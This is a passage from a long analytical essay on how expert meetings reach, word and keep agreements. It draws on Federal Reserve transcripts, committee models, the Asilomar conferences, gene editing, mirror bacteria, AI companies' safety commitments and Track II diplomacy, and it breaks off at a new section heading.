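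In the discussion of interest rates, the average member spoke about 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The use of numbers rose by 45%. Members gave longer speeches and talked to each other less. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, heard from colleagues that the presentations used to be more spontaneous. By his time most members read from written remarks, and he soon did the same.

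Some of this may only reflect editing, because after 1993 the staff lightly edited the transcripts and may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. They expected publication to affect newer members more, because those members had more to gain or lose from what outsiders thought of them.

In a comparison of members about 20 years apart in experience, the newer members increased their use of numbers in the prepared part by 48% of the earlier average, relative to the veterans, and covered a wider range of topics, which looks like better preparation. In the discussion of interest rates, they cut back their questions by 52% of the earlier average, relative to the veterans, and kept to a narrower set of topics. They also became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan, with their estimated probability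 of not dissenting rising by 3.5% of its earlier average, relative to the veterans.

The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for preparation. The 3.5% figure comes from a measure that uses the topics a member talked about to predict dissent. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded record of who had disagreed aloud, the difference between newer and experienced members was not statistically significant. They also found that other members, Greenspan in particular, took up the newer members' topics more often after 1993. They concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

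None of this shows whether the committee gave better advice. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate that from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They counted a recommendation as correct if it suited the state of the economy, meaning lower rates in a recession and higher rates in a boom. They estimated that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, although secrecy did better in booms. They attribute the overall improvement to members holding back their personal leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. If they are right, some of the disagreement that disappeared after 1993 was unhelpful bias. However, the estimate depends heavily on a model of what members knew and wanted, so it is less reliable than a count of questions.

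The Federal Reserve also differs from a conference in that its members meet eight times a year, have staff to prepare them and set the interest rate. Experts who gather once for a long weekend may not prepare more carefully just because a transcript will appear five years later. The reluctance to disagree in front of outsiders seems more likely to carry over to conferences, because experts there have reputations too.

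### Where the argument goes when a meeting opens

Greenspan had also predicted that members would start settling matters one to one before the official meeting. The 2006 paper by Swank and colleagues explains why they might. If members dislike showing disagreement and the official meeting is open, they can argue beforehand in private and then present a united position for the record.

Meyer's memoir describes something similar. The governors met without the regional presidents on the Monday before each committee meeting, and he recalled a real exchange of ideas there. The committee meeting the next day consisted largely of "prepackaged presentations". This fits the table above, in which voiced disagreement fell much more among the governors than among the presidents.

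Hansen and colleagues doubt that private sessions explain their results, because the results became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who had no such sessions. Both accounts may be right. The governors could have moved their arguments to Monday's private sessions while the presidents became more guarded in the meeting itself.

Opening the official session may show outsiders less of the argument than they expect. At Asilomar, for example, the organisers taped the sessions and let in the press, but wrote the provisional statement among themselves overnight.

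### Why experts close ranks

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) gives a simple model of why a committee would hide its disagreements. Two experts must decide whether to go ahead with a project. Each is either competent and correctly judges whether the project will turn out well, or incompetent and does no better than a coin toss. Neither knows which they are. Both want to make the right decision, but they also want outsiders to think they are competent.

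Two competent experts always agree in this model, so if they disagree, at least one is incompetent. Suppose outsiders begin by giving each expert a 50% chance of being competent. They should raise this to 60% if they learn that the two agreed, and lower it to 33% if they learn that the two disagreed. Both experts therefore gain by claiming that they agreed, including the one who lost the argument. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said that members should argue in meetings but "close ranks in public".

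The wish to look united can also change the decision. In the 2006 paper by Swank and colleagues, a committee of three should change the interest rate only if all three members privately favour a change. Outsiders see the decision but not the discussion. If the committee follows the rule and changes the rate, outsiders can infer that everyone agreed, and their estimate of each member's competence rises from 50% to 64%. If the committee leaves the rate alone, they cannot tell whether the members agreed or were split, and the estimate falls to 46%. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes vote for a change when only two of them privately favour it.

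Experts at a conference face a similar choice between publishing a joint statement and going home without one. A statement suggests that they agreed and having none looks like failure, so some participants may sign a text they have doubts about, especially near a deadline.

The more often divided groups present a united front, the less an outsider can learn from unanimity. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a group agreed or was split. If split groups always present a united front, a unanimous statement should leave the reader's estimate at 50%. If they do so half the time, the chance that the group agreed rises to 67%. At the Federal Reserve, most disagreement did not show up in formal votes. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

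The weakest assumption in the model is that competent people always agree. In 1975 able biologists disagreed about recombinant DNA for good reasons. But outsiders may still take disagreement as a sign of incompetence, and experts may hide their disagreements for that reason. The philosopher John Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, writes that expert committees often "jointly accept" a position and leave their differences out of the report. He suggests that one motive is to protect their status as experts.

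Participants in a closed meeting still care what the others in the room think of them. Visser and Swank cite the planning of the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, had doubts but kept quiet in closed White House meetings. He feared that the heads of major government institutions would think a college professor presumptuous for challenging them. A graduate student at Asilomar might have felt much the same.

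### Whether discussion pushes groups to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make a group more extreme, an effect researchers call group polarization. Members who already lean one way hear mostly arguments for that side and want the approval of people who share their view, so they lean further. If group polarization is common, a closed meeting of people who fear a technology would leave them more afraid of it, and a closed meeting of its developers would leave them less afraid.

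Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, tested whether discussion makes groups more extreme. They used data from 21 Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary people chosen largely at random discuss a public question in small groups. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, drawn from 372 groups and 139 issues, the groups moved towards the nearer extreme only 45% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the middle. People changed their views by about 0.2 on average, but they had no general tendency to become more extreme.

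These results are reassuring about well-run citizens' panels but provide little evidence about expert meetings. The organisers of a Deliberative Poll assign people to groups at random, give them balanced briefing materials, do not ask for a consensus, and discourage shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues think these features help explain their results, and that asking a group to agree may encourage conformity and leave more room for polarization. The organisers of an expert meeting typically invite people who know each other's work and ask them to approve a text. At Asilomar in 1975, the organisers also held repeated votes by show of hands.

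The participants at Asilomar do not seem to have moved to an extreme, though, since they started far apart and settled on graded precautions. Group polarization is probably a greater danger when everyone invited already leans the same way, so the guest list matters here too.

### How a threshold filters a text

Even when a discussion is frank, the rule for approving the final text affects what the text can include. Suppose 100 people attend a meeting and the organisers keep only the clauses that at least 90 of them support. Eleven objectors can then remove any clause, even if the other 89 want it.

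For example, 12 of the 100 might work for companies that train large AI systems and another 12 for defence ministries. One clause would limit the size of training runs, and another would ban a type of weapon. If the company employees oppose the limit and the officials oppose the ban, each clause has 88 supporters and both fail. Neither group has a reason to oppose a clause that asks developers to take safety seriously, so it passes. The published text then contains only the general clause, although a large majority wanted all three.

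Small differences in how likely participants are to object can decide whether a clause survives. If 11 objections block a clause and each of the 100 participants independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the clause passes about 99% of the time. At 10% it passes about 58% of the time, and at 15% only about 10%. Real objections are not independent, because people with the same employer tend to object to the same things. Organisers who invite 11 people with a shared interest have in effect given that interest a veto.

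Voting on clauses one at a time also makes it harder to trade concessions. The company employees might accept a limit on training runs in return for a promise that their rivals would face it too. They would have little reason to accept it if participants could approve the limit and then reject the promise.

Drafters can usually keep a disputed clause by making it vaguer. "Developers should not train systems above a stated size until an outside body has tested them" might become "developers should test powerful systems appropriately". More people can accept the second version because each can decide what "appropriately" means. The participants may then leave with different ideas of what they agreed to.

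A high threshold is useful because it stops a bare majority from claiming to speak for a whole field, and a specific clause that passes it deserves to be taken seriously. The 1975 Asilomar statement would probably have passed at 90%, since only about five of roughly 150 people voted against it, even though it required precautions that many laboratories could not yet provide. But the participants also gained from approving the statement, because doing so ended the moratorium. People seem more willing to accept a burdensome clause when they would also lose something by rejecting it.

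### The Asilomar AI Principles and the Singapore Consensus

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought more than 100 AI researchers and other experts to the same conference centre at Asilomar. Its staff had drawn up a list of possible principles from earlier reports and asked participants for comments in advance. At the meeting, small groups discussed parts of the list and sometimes wrote alternative versions. The organisers then surveyed participants on each version and kept a principle only if at least 90% agreed with it, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

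The final wording is vague in places, as one would expect from the 90% threshold. One principle reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", with no mention of who should avoid the race or what they would have to give up. Another is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but it includes no standard. The participants did address some difficult subjects. They agreed that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures", which was fairly bold to put in writing in 2017, though they left open what would count as strict.

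The threshold may be only part of the explanation. The organisers set out to write principles, which are general by nature, and the participants had no moratorium to end and no regulator waiting for a text. The published list also leaves out the versions that failed, so it does not show whether the participants rejected stricter wording or nobody proposed any.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of priorities for AI safety research that came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The organisers updated it after a second conference in May 2026, where more than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. For the update, the writers started with proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by about 30 governments, and from other research agendas. They sent a draft to a steering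 committee and all the participants, then revised it several times in response to written comments and in-person discussion. They had drafted the 2025 text in much the same way. In their account of the process, they mention neither a vote nor a threshold.

Revising a text through comments leaves less evidence of disagreement than voting. A participant can ask the writers to soften a sentence, and readers of the final version will not know that a stronger one existed or how many people preferred it. The writers also decide which comments to accept, so they have some of the power that the five organisers had over the published statement in 1975. The 2026 text names its contributors and their employers, so readers can at least see that developers were involved.

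The writers avoided many disputes by limiting the scope to technical research and leaving out research on AI policy. They also emphasised "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies and countries can cooperate without giving up much competitive advantage. Within these limits the text is often specific. The writers warn, for instance, that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons. After a year of increasing incidents, they also added a section on how society can prepare for misuse and failures.

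The Singapore Consensus is much less specific about what developers must do. One of its priorities is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for AI systems that could undermine human control. All the participants, including those whose employers might later be bound by such lines, could support research into where to draw them. The organisers had not asked for rules, so the lack of them is not a failure, but a government that cites the document in support of a particular limit would be claiming more than the participants agreed to.

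### When a consensus deserves trust

Expert panels can state uncertainty and disagreement precisely instead of resorting to vague wording. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. IPCC authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. When they remain uncertain, they use standard terms tied to probabilities, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. They can also describe competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Bommasani argued that AI policy had no real mechanism for forming a consensus, and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, develop one. The paper predates the United Nations' own scientific panel on AI.

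In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to distrust a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity encourages the group to hide its differences. They care about the quality of the deliberation, which they think improves when there is a minority that the others cannot dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a position stand as the group's own even though some still disagree with it, because the dissenters accept that the group considered their objections properly. The group then reports the disagreement along with the position.

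An outsider would apply this test by asking the people who lost the argument whether they had a fair hearing. A reported split can then be more convincing than a unanimous statement, because a committee that cared only about its reputation would have hidden it.

Participants at the 1975 Asilomar meeting argued for days and heard a minority report. But Cohen, who voted against the final statement, and Anderson, who voted for it, both felt they had not had a proper chance to consider it.

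Organisers could make the test easier to apply by publishing the vote on each clause, the versions that failed and a short explanation from those who objected. They could do this even under the Chatham House Rule, as long as nothing they published identified the objectors.

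## Whether those who agreed keep the agreement

A participant may leave a closed meeting intending to keep the agreement, then return to an employer who was not there. Suppose the research heads of two AI companies have promised each other not to train a model above a certain size for a year. After six months, one of them hears that a third company, which promised nothing, is catching up. Her investors ask why she is holding back, and some of her best engineers talk about leaving. Nobody outside the company could tell if she started a training run above the limit. If the promise was vaguely worded, she may not even consider the run a breach.

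### When keeping a promise pays

Game theory offers a rough way to weigh these pressures. Treat the agreement as a game that two parties play over and over, each deciding in every period whether to keep it. Five quantities matter:

- T is what a party gets in a period when it breaks the agreement and the other keeps it.
- R is what each gets when both keep it.
- P is what each gets when both break it.
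- d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to the next period compared with this one.
- q is the chance per period that the other side notices a breach, which ends the agreement for good.

A party that breaks the agreement gains T − R at once. If the other side notices, the party loses R − P in every later period. All the later periods together count d/(1 − d) times as much as the present one, so the expected loss is q·(R − P)·d/(1 − d). Restraint pays if this loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives the usual form of the condition:

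d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.6. A party that breaks the agreement gains T − R = 2 in the present period. If the other side notices, that party loses R − P = 2 in each later period. The later periods together count 1.5 times as much as the present one, so the total loss is 3. With probability q of being noticed, the expected loss is 3q, and keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if q is at least 2/3. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

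| Change to the example | Lowest q at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| The future matters more (d = 0.9) | 0.11 |
| Mutual breach is worse (P = −1) | 0.33 |
| Cheating pays more (T = 6) | 1 |
| Cheating pays more still (T = 7) | None: even certain detection is not enough |

The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the changes means much. The condition leaves out penalties from outsiders, such as a funder or a court, and assumes that each party cares only about its own payoff. It also leaves out what a party gets when it keeps its promise and the other does not, which is often the worst result and matters a great deal to anyone thinking of holding back alone.

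### The DNA moratorium

The scientists who signed the 1974 Berg letter could not punish anyone who ignored the moratorium it called for. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that even biologists who disagreed with the moratorium observed it.

Those who agreed to the halt had little to gain by cheating. It was due for review at Asilomar within months, and the signatories had kept the list of forbidden experiments short partly so that colleagues would accept it. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, because a biologist benefits from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation. The field was also small, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects this made a voluntary consensus easier to reach.

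Journals helped by publishing the call for a moratorium, so no specialist could plausibly claim not to have heard of it. Funding mattered less than it did for the later NIH guidelines because no funder enforced the moratorium. Still, scientists who depended on NIH grants had an obvious reason not to defy the Academy's committee.

The evidence for perfect compliance is weaker than it sounds. Grace relied on published histories and on interviews with people such as Berg and Baltimore. Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, so a scientist who secretly broke it would have gone undetected. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that colleagues thought their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the process, thought he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had affected his own research.

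Companies did not have to follow the later NIH guidelines, but Grace reports that they did, often more rigorously than universities. They had more money for safety and strong commercial reasons to comply. Compliance did come under pressure when researchers were competing for a discovery. In 1977 the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that researchers in San Francisco, who were competing to isolate the rat insulin gene, had used a plasmid before the NIH certified it.

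### Gene-edited babies

In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined a small invitation-only meeting in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR, a tool that had made it much easier to alter chosen genes. The participants wrote in *Science* that they strongly discouraged attempts to make heritable changes in people for the time being. A much larger public summit followed in Washington in December. Baltimore chaired its organising committee, which said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of such editing unless researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

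Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus.

It is clearer that He Jiankui did wrong than that he broke a promise. The organising committee had issued the 2015 statement in its own name, and he had not signed it. He did take part in a smaller meeting on gene editing at Berkeley in January 2017, so he knew the debate well. But when a committee announces a norm on behalf of a worldwide field, most people in that field have heard of it but have not agreed to be bound by it.

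The experts had also changed their wording from "not unless" to "yes, if". The two can describe the same policy, but an ambitious scientist will find the second much more encouraging. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible one day, under strict oversight, to prevent serious disease where there was no reasonable alternative. The committee meant these as demanding conditions, but He Jiankui treated the report as support and cited it in defence of his project. This was a poor reading, because there was a reasonable alternative. Fertility doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child.

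A few people knew before the announcement. The Associated Press reported that in April 2018 He Jiankui wrote to Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, about the pregnancy. Mello disapproved but did not make it public. In the condition above, q depends on whether someone who notices a breach will report it, and the scientists who heard about the pregnancy had no clear place to report it.

A Chinese court, rather than his profession, punished He Jiankui, sentencing him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The breach did not end the agreement, contrary to the simple model, and other scientists did not rush to follow him. Several asked for a firmer rule. In 2019 Berg and 17 other researchers called in *Nature* for a moratorium of a fixed length, perhaps five years, during which governments would decide on their own rules. Leaders of the national academies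 preferred to work out standards that a trial would have to meet.

That disagreement continues. The organisers of the third international summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and did not set a date for reconsidering it. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium. As of 2026 this remains a request, and no international authority can impose it. The other side now has private funding. By late 2025 a start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, though the company said it would not rush to use the technique.

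### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise many of their targets by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota and the other signatories said that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts.

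The warning carried weight because some of the people who issued it gave something up. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Researchers met again in Paris and Manchester in 2025, where much of the argument was about which steps towards a mirror cell to restrict. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also bring a living mirror cell closer. At the 2025 Asilomar summit, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt worked on the entreaties about mirror life, according to Rice Magazine's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*.

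Funders have unusual leverage here because building a mirror cell would take many years of expensive chemistry with no product to sell along the way. Philanthropic donors have supported the discussions about risk. Their refusal to fund the organism would matter most if the government agencies that pay for basic research also refused.

So far, most biologists have given up nothing by keeping the agreement. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" judged in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so hardly anyone has had an opportunity to break it. The agreement will be harder to keep if a laboratory gets close, or if drug companies want the intermediate steps for their own reasons. But a mirror bacterium would threaten the people who made it as much as anyone else. If scientists believe that, they will see little to gain from breaking the agreement while others keep it.

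### What AI companies promised governments

AI companies have much more to gain from cheating than the biologists of 1974 did, and outsiders see less of their work. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the files that contain a trained model (its "weights"), and share information about risks.

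The most thorough check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company and indicator, two of them separately searched the material the company had published by the end of 2024. Their scores matched in 363 of 480 cases, about 76%, and they settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

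| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies scored about 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores.) All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

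These scores depend as much on what companies disclosed as on what they did. A company that guarded its weights well and said nothing about it would have scored zero, and there are good security reasons to say little. Other scores are too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that made neither passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

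The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may not be the reason for the gap, because the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most public attention. The study doesn't establish what the companies would have done without the commitments, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything.

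Secrecy also makes a good score less informative. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes a critic who pointed out that outsiders did not know what companies had tested their models for or what they had found, even when the companies said the testing was comprehensive. In terms of the condition, q was low because the White House had set up no way to check. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that six companies signed a new voluntary White House accord in September 2026.

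At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made bolder promises. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By late 2025, 12 had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

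Those scores cover what companies wrote down, so they are weak evidence of whether any company would stop. A more basic weakness of the Seoul promise is that each company sets its own thresholds. A company about to cross one can revise its framework, which makes it hard to tell whether the company has broken the joint promise or only updated its policy.

### A promise made alone

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

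This was a company's own policy, and no rival had promised anything in exchange. In a repeated game, two companies that promise each other to hold back can each threaten to resume if the other cheats. A company that holds back alone has no such threat, because its rivals are already going ahead. Only its conscience and the likely reaction of customers, staff and the public keep it to its policy.

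Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either, which left a weak case for persuading others to act. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. The third was that one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

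The company also argued that a pause by careful developers alone could backfire, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

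The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself on, and it adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi on the change, reports that some of them now regarded safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. That goes too far, because Anthropic did put stricter safeguards in place in May 2025, when its policy required them and the burden was manageable, and it announced the change openly instead of quietly ignoring the old text. But the competition it cited in 2026 was foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment to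 pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing becomes difficult. The argument that pausing alone would do harm may well be right, but if so, the company should not have promised to pause without conditions.

### Holding back together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July 2026, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They said companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

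The signers did not promise to slow down, so none of them can break this agreement. Their belief that automated research is close also makes cooperation harder. If a company thinks the race may be decided within two years, it has little reason to value good relations in year five, so the weight d falls as the prize T rises. The same belief can also make cooperation easier if the companies fear that racing will end in disaster for all of them, because that fear lowers P.

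*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance about the other. AI stocks fell that week, which showed both companies how investors might react. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and press reports. Companies that try to reassure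 each other now risk having their statements used as evidence.

Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, but his own company, Anthropic, kept accelerating. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic broke no agreement, because nobody had yet agreed on a limit. Its acceleration is what one would expect of a company that wants everyone to slow down but will not go first. However, Anthropic invited METR to examine its data, and regular access of that kind would make a future breach much easier to notice.

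OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that outsiders might be able to check. Each company would promise not to pass a certain level of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He also warned of drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

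Anthropic and OpenAI have come close to agreeing on a more direct way of checking on each other. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes how in 2025 they tested each other's publicly available models and published the results, including flaws on both sides. In 2026 they discussed making such tests a legal obligation, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed terms, each company would get access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses and dangers, and would promise not to keep the other's data, according to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

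OpenAI and Anthropic drew up contracts to test each other's AI models, then abandoned the deal for reasons that have not become public. Writing for an investment site, Ehsan (2026) suggests two plausible reasons in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. A rival that tests a model learns where it fails and might use its answers to train a cheaper copy. And if the rival reports a danger in writing and the company releases the model anyway, anyone who later sues could cite the warning.

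Even a signed contract would have covered only models already on sale. The models that matter most for a slowdown are unreleased ones, because a company secretly breaking a promise to hold back would do so with those.

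## How participants carry ideas home: Pugwash and unofficial diplomacy

Biologists could keep the 1974 moratorium by not doing certain experiments, and an AI company can decide not to train a model. Scientists who met to discuss nuclear weapons had no such power, because governments owned the weapons. They could only go home and try to persuade people who had not heard the discussion.

Such meetings are a form of Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between influential people from rival countries or groups. (Track I is official diplomacy, and a Track 1.5 meeting is an unofficial one that some officials attend.) Participants can propose an idea without committing anybody to it. The idea matters only if it moves from the meeting into official policy or public debate, which is called transfer.

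### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran small private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for many years. Rouhana, who ran some of them with Kelman, reviews this kind of work critically in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*. In these workshops, a few social scientists guide the discussion. Each side explains what it needs, what it fears and what its leaders could not accept politically. Then the two sides look for ideas that both societies might accept.

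In an earlier version, devised by John Burton, political leaders chose the participants and received whatever solution the group reached. Kelman and Rouhana instead looked for influential people who did not hold office, such as heads of think tanks, senior journalists, former high-ranking officials and leaders of grass-roots organisations. A serving minister would have to defend the government's position, and the other side might treat a stray remark as an offer. An ordinary citizen could speak freely, but no leader would be expecting to hear what the citizen had learned.

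For a workshop to have any effect outside the room, participants have to learn something, remember it at home and then use it, and some drop out at each step. Suppose 20 people attend and 80% learn something important. If half of those retain it a few months later, and 40% of those who retain it act on it, only about three of the 20 will have used what they learned.

Rouhana saw some of this loss himself in a group of high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians who met repeatedly for several years. At each meeting, there were signs that participants could not always apply what they had learned at earlier ones. At home they had heard a steady stream of bad news about the other side, with nobody there to explain how the other side saw it. He calls this "unlearning", and thinks participants often need to relearn the same things when they meet again.

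### The re-entry problem

The re-entry problem is the difficulty of defending views changed by a meeting to people who were not there. A participant has nothing to pass on unless the meeting changed her views, but if it changed them a great deal, her colleagues may decide that she has gone over to the other side and stop listening.

Participants can present their new views in terms their own side will accept. Suppose a retired general comes back convinced that a border post makes war more likely because it frightens the neighbouring country. If he tells his former colleagues this, they may accuse him of siding with the enemy. If he says instead that the post costs too much to defend, they may agree to close it, but they will not have learned that it frightens the neighbours, so they may build a similar one elsewhere. Rouhana warns that repackaging an idea in this way can strip it of much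 of its value.

The choice of participants makes the problem worse, because many of the people who accept an invitation already saw their opponents as human beings. They have less to learn than the people at home and may seem less typical of them. Such people are a good choice for a pleasant and productive meeting, but an organiser who wants transfer might do better with a sceptic whom other sceptics trust.

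Researchers have measured little of this. Rouhana found anecdotes but no empirical evidence that workshops achieved even their immediate aims, let alone changed the course of a conflict. Kelman argued that his workshops had contributed to the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians by preparing future negotiators, supplying ideas and improving the political atmosphere. All three contributions are plausible, but Rouhana saw no clear evidence for them and thought people in the field tended to overestimate their own effect.

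Later work has not filled the gap. Stephen Clare, in a report for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found one statistical analysis in which Track II diplomacy made a successful negotiation more likely. He gave it little weight, partly because it was not an experiment. Governments on better terms tend to permit more unofficial meetings, so researchers can easily mistake a result of good relations for their cause.

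### How Pugwash began

With so little general evidence, advocates of Track II diplomacy usually point to the Pugwash conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others called for an end to the arms race. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first conference in 1957. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

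The Soviet government did not respect the Pugwash rule that people take part as private individuals. It decided who could attend from the Soviet Union, monitored the participants and hoped they would spread its propaganda. One of them was a KGB agent. The Soviet scientists faced an unusually severe re-entry problem. They could lose their place at the conferences if they openly contradicted their government, but Western participants would have no reason to trust them if they only repeated the official line. They seem to have managed this well, and by the mid-1960s the government's control had loosened.

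The conferences led to smaller meetings, including a Soviet-American study group on disarmament. These meetings mattered a great deal because few people change their minds about nuclear strategy during a single conference.

### Why a defence could be dangerous

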